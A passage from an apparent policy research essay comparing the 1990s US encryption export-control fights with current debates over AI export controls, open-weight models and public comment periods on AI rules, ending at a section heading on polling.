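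NIST adopted the standard anyway, in February 1994. In a fact sheet, it said that many of the hostile comments reflected misunderstanding, or scepticism about the promise that the standard would stay voluntary. It ruled that the public did not need to comment on who would hold the keys. It did accept some technical suggestions. One commenter had pointed out that police should be able to hear both sides of a conversation, so NIST made wiretapping easier by requiring both directions of a call to use the same session key.

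Polls from the time look just as lopsided and should be read with as much care. In a survey of 1,000 Americans commissioned by Time (1994) and CNN, two-thirds said that keeping phone calls private mattered more than preserving the police's ability to tap them. Some 80 per cent opposed the Clipper chip "when informed" about it. Most respondents had presumably never thought about the chip, so the second result depends on what the interviewers told them. A pollster could truthfully have described the chip as a device that let the government listen in, or as one that let police go on listening to drug dealers. Two months later, Leahy (1994), a Democratic senator who opposed the chip, told a hearing that 80 per cent of the American people opposed the programme, omitting the "when informed" condition.

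A week after the attacks of September 2001, the headlines had reversed, now reporting that a majority of Americans wanted laws against encryption. The pollster, Witt (2001), sent the full question to a technology mailing list in *Majority of Americans want anti-encryption laws, poll says*. The question began by telling people that encryption often protects the privacy of calls and email. The policy did not change, as Diffie and Landau argued soon afterwards in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Public opinion may have encouraged the opponents in 1994, but it shifted too easily to explain the result.

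### How the alliance formed

Cryptographers objected to an algorithm they were not allowed to inspect, and civil libertarians objected to the government holding everyone's keys. Computer companies expected foreign customers to refuse any product whose communications the U.S. government could decrypt. These groups did not have to agree on reasons to work together, and within weeks of the April announcement they were signing the same letters.

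In May 1993 the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, whose members included privacy advocates along with Apple, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Lotus, Microsoft and Sun, wrote to Clinton about the Clipper chip. In the same period 26 large computer companies told a government advisory board, through their trade association, that encryption could no longer be left to a small circle of security experts. In January 1994 CPSR organised a letter from more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy advocates, including Diffie, Hellman and Zimmermann, and a petition against the chip gathered over 50,000 signatures. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF, had also founded Lotus, which made it easier for privacy advocates and the computer industry to talk.

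The alliance included radicals and religious conservatives. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who organised by mailing list, planned a boycott of AT&T for agreeing to put the chip in a telephone. AT&T was also signing letters against the government's policy at the time, and it employed Blaze. The Christian television programme *The 700 Club* broadcast a warning about the chip in October 1993, according to EFF's archive. Critics in Congress included the Democrats Leahy and Ed Markey and the Republicans Conrad Burns and John Ashcroft.

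Much of the lobbying power came from business. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, met all day with Bill Gates of Microsoft to discuss how to bring down the rules, and Gates sent him to lobbyists with access to Clinton's circle. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that Microsoft dominated the trade associations and was "very supportive" of the civil liberties groups. Baker spent those years losing to the alliance, so he has some reason to describe the privacy groups as useful to business. But the two sides did have ties. The industry-funded Center for Democracy and Technology coordinated the 1997 study in which Diffie, Blaze and others concluded that key escrow would be costly and insecure. This looks a lot like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that here the two groups met, signed letters and shared experts.

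As the fight went on, trade replaced privacy as the argument politicians heard most. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. Burns told internet users in 1996 that the government should get out of the way of the global market. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research organisation, projected in 1998 that export controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. These arguments closely resemble the competition version of today's national security framing, with German, Israeli and Swiss firms in place of Chinese laboratories. The alliance used them to defeat an argument much like the dangerous-capability version.

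The alliance disagreed on some issues, and officials tried to divide it. In 1994 Congress passed a law requiring phone companies to keep their digital networks open to lawful wiretaps. Some privacy groups had negotiated over the bill and won a clause exempting carriers from decrypting messages that customers had encrypted themselves, while others had wanted to defeat the bill outright.

In October 1996 the administration made an offer better suited to industry. For two years, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a revised form of escrow in which private firms could hold the keys. The licences lasted six months at a time, and a company that showed no progress could lose its licence. Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, RSA and seven others formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty members. But within a year Bidzos wrote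 in *The New York Times* that the plan amounted to giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had not wanted to rebuff the government. The selective licences won cooperation, but the companies still wanted unrestricted exports and went back to pursuing them.

### The speech cases

The civil liberties wing also went to court, arguing that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, meaning that people need the government's permission before they speak. Courts rarely allow prior restraints.

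Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle, which turned a type of function that Americans could freely export into an encryption system that they could not. EFF sponsored his suit in 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in San Francisco that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She later held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, noting that it set no time limit for decisions and gave no right to judicial review. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the government's replacement rules, but the government won a stay while it appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one in May 1999 and limited its ruling to source code. That September the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges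 could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules first.

Karn sued over his disk, but Judge Charles Richey, in Washington, dismissed the case in March 1996, calling the export decision a "political question" for the elected branches. The appeals court returned the case to him in 1997 because responsibility for the rules had moved to another department. That department also refused to allow the disk's export.

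Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to teach a simple encryption program to classes that included foreign students. Jarvis and Martin report that a judge granted him a preliminary injunction in late 1996. But in 1998 a district judge ruled against him, holding that source code mostly performs a function, like a machine, and that the export rules did not violate the First Amendment. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new export rules.

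Two appeals courts sided with the civil libertarians on an important principle, but one withdrew its opinion and the other ruled after the government had already relaxed the controls. No appeals court issued a final judgment striking them down.

### From the State Department to five committees

In November 1996, while Bernstein's case was under way, Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The transfer did not immediately help business, although the Commerce Department exists partly to promote trade. Exporters still needed licences, the Justice Department gained a part in reviewing them, and violators faced up to ten years in prison. Judge Patel thought the new rules "even less friendly to speech" than the old ones. The government later gave companies relief by changing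 the licence conditions.

The effect of venue is clearer in Congress, where one bill went through five committees in 1997. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have relaxed export controls and barred the government from requiring key escrow. The House Judiciary and International Relations committees approved versions close to what he wanted. The National Security Committee then rewrote the bill to keep strong export controls and give defence officials a veto. The Intelligence Committee went further and added a requirement that encryption products sold inside the United States give police access to the readable text, which the sponsors had set out to prohibit. The Commerce Committee voted down a similar mandate and preferred a centre to help police deal with encryption.

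Within a few months, committees of the same chamber, with the same party in the majority, had produced opposite versions of the same bill. Each committee heard from different witnesses and felt responsible for a different part of the government. This is strong evidence for the venue theory, and it also suggests what a campaigner can get from a favourable committee. Friendly versions kept the issue alive and showed how much support the bill had, but opponents needed to stop it at only one stage. The Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, never sent the bill there.

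In March 1998 the opponents of control formed a larger organisation, Americans for Computer Privacy, which united more than a hundred companies and dozens of trade associations with civil liberties, taxpayer and pro-family groups. It paid for lobbyists and advertising. By then the companies were clearly the senior partners, and despite the alliance's name, the members who funded it were mostly concerned about exports. When Goodlatte reintroduced the SAFE Act in 1999, more than half the House co-sponsored it. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) compares that support with the large majority that voted in 2015 to deny funds for government-mandated back doors.

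The administration gave way in stages. In 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and it allowed stronger encryption for banks, insurers, health care and online merchants in more than forty countries. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a one-time review. The detailed rules followed on 14 January 2000 and also let programmers post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe the rules as the product of a long tug of war between the computer industry and the government, and report that industry saw them as a victory.

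The Pentagon publicly supported the relaxation of encryption export controls rather than presenting it as a defeat. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said at the press conference that the national security establishment strongly supported the change and had written its first draft, the journalist Rachel Chalmers reported. Officials may have decided they would rather have foreigners use American products, which they could examine during the review, than products they knew nothing about. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, gave this reason to Jarvis and Martin.

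### Why the controls fell

The two fullest accounts disagree about what decided the fight. Kehl and her colleagues credit a sustained, coordinated campaign by companies, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. They wrote in 2015 at the Open Technology Institute, which was then campaigning against new demands for back doors, so they had a reason to present campaigning as effective. They also call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin point out that the administration was still promoting key escrow three years later. Both can be right, since Blaze's discovery helped end the chip and the government then pursued the same policy through software.

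Jarvis and Martin requested 55 interviews with participants and got 11, in early 2021, including Baker, Bidzos, Denning, Reinsch and Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House committee on encryption. These interviews are weak evidence, because the memories were more than twenty years old and participants tend to remember their own part as decisive. Bidzos credited the lobbying he had helped to organise. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC, which had backed legal challenges, thought the court rulings were influential. Testimony that runs against the speaker's interest is more persuasive. Denning, who had publicly defended the chip, thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. McConnell, who had tried to make the policy work, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

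Industry's main argument was that foreigners would not buy products if Washington held the keys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. American companies could then say that escrowed products had no market even among allies. Nobody seems to have tested this claim properly. Baker thought that separate escrow systems for each country might have been commercially acceptable, but recalled that "nobody looked too closely" and that nobody relied on the NSA for market research. The outcome came to depend on foreign demand, a subject on which the NSA lacked the authority it had on terrorism.

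The ease of copying software had a less direct effect on policy than people often suppose. Several interviewees thought PGP had little or no effect because ordinary people found it too hard to use. Baker said the NSA would gladly have let small companies and hobbyists write all the encryption they liked, since their programs usually contained exploitable mistakes. Officials instead feared strong encryption built into products that everyone bought. Still, the spread of code around the world supported the companies' claim that controls were futile, and McConnell recalled a general feeling in government by late 1997 that it was too late to contain encryption.

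The influence of the court cases is the hardest to judge. McConnell said that none of the policy papers sent to the president mentioned the cases as material, but Richard George, a senior NSA official, told the researchers that the rulings and public anger had brought the policy "to its knees". Jarvis and Martin side with McConnell, but their study ends in 1997, when key escrow faded, so it cannot establish why the export rules fell two years later. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, and the administration announced its retreat in September. The timing may be a coincidence, because industry pressure was also at its height, but a government that expected to lose in court would have had a good reason to change the rules first.

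The companies' interest in foreign markets probably decided the outcome, and the privacy groups made that interest easier to defend in public. Baker, who had fought both, concluded that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", but he doubted that the privacy groups could have won alone. The security claim had persuaded the president, the vice president and the FBI. The simplest explanation for its failure came from Reinsch, who said that companies had to build the product and did not want to. In securitization theory, an audience must accept the threat, and in this case the manufacturers were the audience that could block the policy.

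The victory was also less complete than it looked. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe an NSA effort, begun around 2000, to secretly weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing technical standards. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. If so, the alliance kept control of the public venues, but some decisions about encryption moved out of its sight.

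### What carries over to AI

Advanced AI models come from a small number of companies, whereas one person could write an encryption program, as Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger each did. A government can therefore restrict AI exports with one letter, as the Commerce Department showed with Anthropic in June 2026, but it could not do the same to thousands of programmers. The foreign-competition argument against controls still holds in part, because foreigners whom Washington cuts off can download Chinese models. In the 1990s, foreign alternatives were mainly an argument for relaxing export controls, but Leicht points out that Chinese leadership in open-weight models also gives officials a reason to restrict those models, as products of theft or a threat to the American market.

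A file of model weights copies as easily as the encryption program PGP did, and nobody can recall it after publication. The lesson of the encryption fights therefore still applies, and both sides can use it. Open-source advocates can argue that controls on published weights are futile, while security officials can argue that the time to act is before publication. The officials' case is stronger than it was for encryption because, as Leicht stresses, people who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards with further training.

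Building or running the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of specialised hardware, which is visible, expensive and hard to move. Leicht's larger point is that the government and the leading laboratories depend on each other. The government needs the laboratories for its strategic edge and for the stock market, and the laboratories need its goodwill, so they accept controls that software companies would have fought. He also expects control to become easier to keep, since a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and detect rivals. But he expects today's dangerous capabilities to run on consumer hardware eventually. Controls on data centres can delay that, but how long they can do so is a technical question that the encryption fights don't help answer.

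**Whether weights are speech.** In 1994 John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, described a continuum that ran from a book about cryptography, through printed source code, electronic source code and a working program, to a machine that only encrypts. Rights went from full to absent along it, and nobody knew where the line fell. Model weights are hard to place on that scale. They resemble a working program because they are billions of numbers that no one reads as text, and the Ninth Circuit's panel ruled only on source code. The Sixth Circuit protected code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights poorly unless a court accepts that researchers publish weights to communicate and study findings. The procedural half of Bernstein's case should apply more easily. Patel objected to a licensing system with no deadlines and no judicial review, and a company that receives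 an is-informed letter could make much the same complaint without first proving that its model is speech. But the company would have to be willing to sue, and a laboratory has far more to lose from annoying the government than Bernstein did.

In the 1990s nearly every software company wanted to sell abroad and disliked the same export rule, yet the administration briefly drew more than fifty firms into key recovery by offering them better licences. The AI industry is already divided over testing and export controls, so officials would need a smaller inducement to split it. Companies and privacy advocates also have less goodwill toward each other than they did then. A speaker from Signal, the encrypted messaging service, warned security researchers that they could not repeat the tactics of the 1990s and described AI companies' demand for data as a driver of surveillance. A privacy group may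 defend an AI company against the state on one issue and treat it as a surveillance problem on the next.

Denning, who had advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Officials were predicting a harm, and opponents could ask, as Leahy did, why any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code that the government could open. Officials today can point to AI models that have already broken into other people's systems. Leicht thinks open-source advocates will lose if they reuse the old arguments, and advises them to work on ways to remove a model's dangerous abilities so that outsiders cannot easily restore them. Doing so would mean accepting part of the security claim, which the encryption alliance never had to do.

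The FBI and the NSA had allies such as Denning, but no substantial campaign group outside government was asking for key escrow. Civil libertarians could therefore treat the dispute as the state against everyone else, and both left-wing and religious groups could join them without opposing their usual allies. AI safety groups now ask for controls on principle, and they have members, donors and sympathetic legislators. Civil libertarians who try to rebuild the 1990s alliance will find that some of the people best able to criticise an AI laboratory or an agency oppose them, or support them on one measure and oppose them on the next.

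## What the groups told government agencies

Until 2026, federal agencies regularly asked the public what to do about AI, and companies, campaigners and thousands of individuals wrote back. Because these letters are dated and mostly signed, they show what organisations were willing to request in their own names and which groups used security arguments before officials began to act on those arguments.

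### How a comment period works

Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sets a deadline for written comments, which anyone may submit. The agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. Agencies sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they collect comments. They can also publish a request for information, which does not commit them to any action.

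The act exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and the Commerce Department has treated export controls as exempt on that basis. The department may invite comments on them but does not have to.

A signed comment is good evidence of an organisation's official position, and a joint comment is evidence of a coalition. Neither shows how much the organisation cares or what its lobbyists say in private. Firms may also leave their most careful arguments to others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from 40 federal AI dockets (the public files on individual rules or requests) and counted the sources each commenter cited. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses. The researchers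 suspect that firms send informal letters and leave the legal case to their associations.

Agencies often answer comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love thinks officials answer objections partly to protect their rules in court, so an agency's discussion of a group's letter is poor evidence that the group influenced the rule.

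### The intrusion-software rule of 2015

In 2015 commenters stopped an export control that officials had justified on national security grounds. The Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states, coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. In December 2013 its members agreed to control the trade in tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take over the machine. France and Britain had proposed the controls because Western companies were selling spyware and surveillance systems to repressive governments.

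The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the American version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), on 20 May 2015. It proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The rule would have covered systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, equipment for monitoring internet traffic, and the technology for developing intrusion software, including proprietary research on security flaws. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that could exploit a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

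People who defend computers use many of the same tools as people who attack them. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so an American engineer might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Hughes Hubbard's *Uncertain Fate of Cybersecurity Export Rule Following Congressional Inquiry* reports that commenters also worried about "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

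The bureau received 264 comments, according to the House Oversight Committee. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for the rule, told Congress that the comments were "virtually all" negative. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule's vague wording would damage American cyber-defence companies and the researchers who worked with them.

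Civil libertarians supported the purpose of the controls but worried that they were too broad. In joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), EFF, Access, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Human Rights Watch, the Open Technology Institute and the researcher Collin Anderson described how Western firms had equipped governments in Egypt, Libya and Syria. They also warned that a broad rule could again restrict researchers, as in the encryption fights of the 1990s. They asked for licence exceptions for security software and looser treatment of testing tools sold to private users. They wanted the review of the remaining sales to focus on human rights, whereas the bureau had listed national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control.

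Counting negative comments hides disagreement among the commenters. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* quotes Wolf telling Congress that some commenters thought nobody could implement the underlying control without serious harm to cybersecurity, while others offered ways to fix it. Security companies and rights groups opposed the same draft, but many of the companies would have been happy with no rule, unlike the rights groups.

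The Washington Times (2015) reported that, within ten days of the deadline, a Commerce spokesman said a second version of the rule would replace the first. Members of Congress then warned that the controls could endanger national security. In February 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the international agreement itself. In *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, Representative Jim Langevin (2016) told the House that the controls could have been "hugely detrimental to our national security". Critics of the 2015 rule defeated a security claim with another security claim, whereas the software companies of the 1990s had relied mainly on an argument about trade. Using a security claim was easier for the critics because they defended the country's networks.

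The Wassenaar members revised their text in 2017 (Mayer Brown, 2021). Commerce issued a narrower interim final rule in October 2021, which took effect in January 2022 and included a new licence exception for legitimate cybersecurity exports. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) credits the 2015 comments with the narrowing. The new rule was a win for security companies, but it kept a control on spyware, as rights groups had wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), emphasized surveillance.

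The bureau normally adopts whatever Wassenaar members agree to, without asking for comments. The Export Law Blog notes that Wolf called the decision to seek comments on this rule an "unprecedented step". He also admitted that the cybersecurity community understood the rule's key terms differently from the officials who had negotiated them.

### Open-weight models in 2024

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, asked for comments on whether the dangers of publishing powerful open-weight models outweighed the benefits, and whether the government should restrict them. President Biden had ordered the inquiry in Executive Order 14110.

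*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326 comments to the NTIA on open-weight AI models. Individuals sent 241 of them, firms 30, universities and think tanks 25, nonprofits 17 and trade associations 9. The 81 anonymous individuals strongly favoured open-source AI. In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them yet, so open-source advocates largely got what they wanted.

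Aaronson and Moreno nonetheless conclude that officials were not really listening. They compared the request with consultations in Australia and Colombia and found that none of the three governments publicised its consultation widely or told people what had become of their advice. They were judging whether a dialogue took place, not whether the policy matched the comments. Their complaint that less than one per cent of each population responded seems unreasonable, since one per cent of Americans is more than three million people. Their comparison of who responded is more useful. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and 36 per cent of the published Australian ones, while academics sent 57.5 per cent of those in Colombia. These differences suggest that the comments a government receives depend heavily on how it asks and whom it reaches.

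### Two Commerce rules that did not last

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or held an extremely powerful computing cluster. Companies would have described their training plans, how they protected their model weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. AI safety groups want this kind of reporting, but its legal basis was military need because Congress had passed no AI safety law that the bureau could use instead. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

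A week before Biden left office, the bureau released the AI diffusion rule, an interim final rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. It allowed almost unrestricted chip sales to 18 close allies, set limits for most other countries, and kept the existing bans on sales to China and similar adversaries. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. Open-source advocates thus avoided the control they feared most, while the restrictions fell on chipmakers, cloud firms and closed-model labs. On 13 May 2025, two days before comments were due, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would stifle American innovation and offend friendly countries.

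Abandoned proposals are easy to miss in research. Tran and colleagues kept only dockets that led to a government response such as a report or guidance. That makes sense for studying evidence that officials used, but it tends to leave out cases where a change of government made the comments irrelevant. The best-documented arguments about the diffusion rule's subject come from the Action Plan docket, which was open at the same time.

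### The AI Action Plan request

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on what a national AI plan should contain. Trump had ordered the plan in an executive order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", so commenters knew what kind of answer the administration wanted. The White House (2025) announced in April that it had received over 10,000 comments. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and hosts the comments, lists 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

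Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 organisations' submissions closely and used Google's Gemini model to classify all the comments. Gemini discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. After making some corrections by hand, the researchers counted 16 comments from big technology companies, 249 from smaller technology firms and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They also had the model assign each comment up to two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk".

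The civil society total is almost useless for studying civil libertarians, because it includes individuals, trade associations, governments and banks. The "hawk" label is also too broad. The researchers told the model to apply it to any comment that tied American leadership in AI to international competition, and listed export controls and defence among its typical phrases. A company would count as a hawk whether China was its reason for wanting fewer rules or stricter ones. Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85 per cent of the worldview labels, but models can agree on a label even when it covers opposite policies.

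The close reading is much better evidence, and it showed that the hawks disagreed about openness. Meta, which publishes model weights, opposed export controls on weights, arguing that the controls would help China. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on chips and some weights, and warned that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Carvão and colleagues group Amazon with Anthropic, but this looks like an over-reading, because the passages they quote from Amazon concern classified computing and cyber defence, not the dangers of open models.

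The firms mostly took the positions one would expect from their businesses, as Yandle's theory predicts. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell classified cloud services, asked the government to use them more. The security company CrowdStrike warned that AI gave unskilled attackers the abilities of nation-states. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked for a "SAFETY Act for AI" to protect start-ups from lawsuits, borrowing the name of a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling anti-terrorism technology. OpenAI did not attack open models and said that the country needed both open and closed ones.

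Open-source advocates mostly adopted the competition version of the national security argument. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes the Open Source Initiative's claim that open collaboration "can bolster the competitiveness of US companies on the world stage", which is not an obvious argument for a group that serves programmers everywhere. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes most AI regulation, went much further in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). It argued that if Chinese open models dominated the market, people around the world would absorb the Chinese state's answers to sensitive questions. The group wanted the government to fund open models, override state AI laws and stay out of AI treaties. It also dismissed the evidence for extreme AI dangers as rigged experiments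 by a tiny group of researchers.

EFF asked for public notice and comment before agencies bought AI systems, so that outsiders could "weed out bogus products", and it defended the work of state legislatures. Carvão and colleagues conclude that civil society groups rejected national security as the dominant way to think about AI. That fits EFF, but another of their examples contradicts it. Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation used the language of security to argue for protecting elections, warning that AI's power to manipulate voters threatened "free societies and national security".

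| Organisation and docket | Camp | What it asked for | Version of the security framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF and five co-signers, intrusion software, 2015 | Civil libertarians | Narrow controls on spyware, with exceptions for security research | None; human rights |
| EFF, Action Plan, 2025 | Civil libertarians | Public notice and comment before agencies buy AI | None; fairness and accountability |
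| Open Source Initiative, Action Plan, 2025 | Open-source advocates | Open-source AI as a foundation of the plan | Competition |
| Alliance for the Future, Action Plan, 2025 | Open-source advocates | Public funding for open models; no state rules or treaties | Competition |
| Meta, Action Plan, 2025 | Industry, open weights | No export controls on open weights; federal law to override state laws | Competition |
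| OpenAI, Action Plan, 2025 | Industry, closed models | Federal law to override state laws | Competition |
| Microsoft, Action Plan, 2025 | Industry, cloud | Wider defence and intelligence use of American models | Military-need, but only the access half |
| Anthropic, Action Plan, 2025 | Industry and AI safety | Required testing if security risks appear; export limits on chips and some weights | Dangerous-capability |

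The Microsoft row is relevant to Hegseth's 2026 demand that Anthropic give up control over how the armed forces use its models. In 2025 companies used the military-need argument to sell their products and offered the armed forces access, but in the passages Carvão and colleagues quote, none offers to give up that control.

Carvão and colleagues describe safety advocates as a small but tightly knit coalition, and their two main examples are both companies, Anthropic and Intel. Limits on open weights would not hurt Anthropic, so its letter is not evidence of what a safety group with no commercial interests would have written.

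IAPP's *AI in every home* reports that the White House published the plan in July 2025 with three executive orders, on "woke" AI in government, data centre permits and exports of American AI. The plan encouraged open-weight models and told officials to test advanced models for national security risks, roughly as open-source advocates and Anthropic had each asked. The order on government purchasing addressed political bias in models but not the public comment that EFF had proposed.

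*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared topics in the comments with topics in the finished plan. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, while individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives were less prominent. This suggests that companies may have influenced the plan but does not show it, because the president had announced his priorities before the comment period opened, and companies may simply have repeated them.

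### Whether groups change their wording for the agency

EFF wrote to three very different government bodies: a standards agency in 1993, an export-control bureau in 2015 and a White House office in 2025. These letters are decades apart and concern different technologies, so they are harder to compare than letters an organisation sent to two agencies in the same month about the same proposal.

EFF changed its technical vocabulary each time. In 2015 it and its co-signers wrote fluently about licence exceptions and customer checks because the export bureau needed proposals in that form. Its main reasons changed little. It argued from individual rights and public accountability even when writing to security officials, and it asked the bureau to judge sensitive sales by their effect on human rights. But its policy position changed. It rejected the escrow standard outright in 1993 and accepted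 a limited licence requirement in 2015, probably because the later rule was meant to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to dictators. This pattern is roughly what the Advocacy Coalition Framework predicts for an old organisation with settled beliefs.

It is harder to tell why companies and newer advocates framed their arguments as they did. In the Action Plan docket, firms that disagreed about almost every policy wrote about American leadership in nearly the same terms, as one would expect if they were echoing the title of the president's order. Google, quoted by Abiri, described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, Anthropic bases its case for testing on national security and misuse by adversaries, and leaves out the loss of human control that worries AI safety groups. It may have chosen the argument most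 likely to persuade the new administration, or it may have thought security and misuse were the most pressing risks for government.

OpenAI supported regulation in 2023 but warned against a patchwork of rules in 2025. The agency's identity is only one of several possible explanations, because the company was addressing a different audience under a different president, with far more money at stake. Tran and colleagues' collection would allow a test of this explanation, since many organisations appear in several of its dockets, but their analysis covered the sources that organisations cited, not the reasons they gave.

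The questions an agency asks can shape the record as much as who reads the answers. In 2015 the export bureau asked the public four questions. Two were about the number of extra licence applications, one was about the effect on legitimate security work, and one was about the time needed to fill in forms. The bureau therefore received many answers about burdens. None of the questions were about the victims of spyware, so rights groups had to raise that subject themselves.

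### What the totals hide

Carvão and colleagues call the Action Plan comments a representative snapshot of American opinion, but the comments cannot be representative because people chose whether to write, and those who felt threatened had more reason to do so. The model could fit 463 of the comments into only one worldview. Most of these commenters expressed deep distrust of AI, and many accused developers of stealing copyrighted work. Artists and writers had a campaign and an obvious grievance, while people who were mildly pleased with a chatbot had little reason to comment.

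Organised campaigns also increase the number of comments agencies receive. Tran and colleagues show two nearly identical letters, one from a skilled artist in animation and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both accuse technology companies of demanding special exceptions from copyright law. Such letters are evidence that people care about an issue and that somebody organised a campaign, as EFF did against the Clipper chip. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence.

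Counting every letter gives weight mostly to angry individuals, while removing the short ones leaves mostly organisations with staff to write detailed letters. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals. After they removed mass mailings and other unsuitable files, 2,664 remained. Businesses were the largest group left, with 709. Neither total measures how much support a position has. The totals also help little in judging a coalition's strength, because a single joint letter from EFF and Human Rights Watch is better evidence of an alliance than a thousand separate complaints.

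### Policy without a comment period

The main measures of 2026, including Executive Order 14409, the letter to Anthropic and the unpublished review framework, had no public comment period. Executive orders do not require one.

Officials lose a check on their own mistakes when they negotiate privately with companies. The drafters of the 2015 rule learned by asking that the cybersecurity community understood some of its terms differently than they did. A list of dangerous abilities or a definition of a "covered" model could contain the same kind of error, and a company negotiating privately has little reason to point out an error that mainly hurts its competitors. Developers of open-weight models are especially vulnerable to such errors because they cannot control their users.

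Public comment also helps coalitions form. EFF and Human Rights Watch could write to the export bureau together because they had the same text and a deadline. When a policy is unpublished, groups must react to leaks and press statements, and a safety group and a civil liberties group may discover only afterwards that they objected to the same clause. The groups also make fewer written commitments that others can hold them to. Companies still have access through meetings and contracts, which is close to what securitization theory predicts.

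Officials can reasonably answer that comment periods take time and some details must stay secret. More than six years passed between the 2015 proposal and the rule that replaced it, which would be too long to wait if a new model could break into banks. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, less than a third of the time it gave the public to comment in 2015. But an interim final rule can take effect immediately and invite comments later, and officials can ask for comments on the review criteria without revealing any model's weaknesses. The urgency argument is also much weaker for the framework than for the letter, because the government plans to use the framework on models that do not exist yet.

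## What polls show about security wording and party

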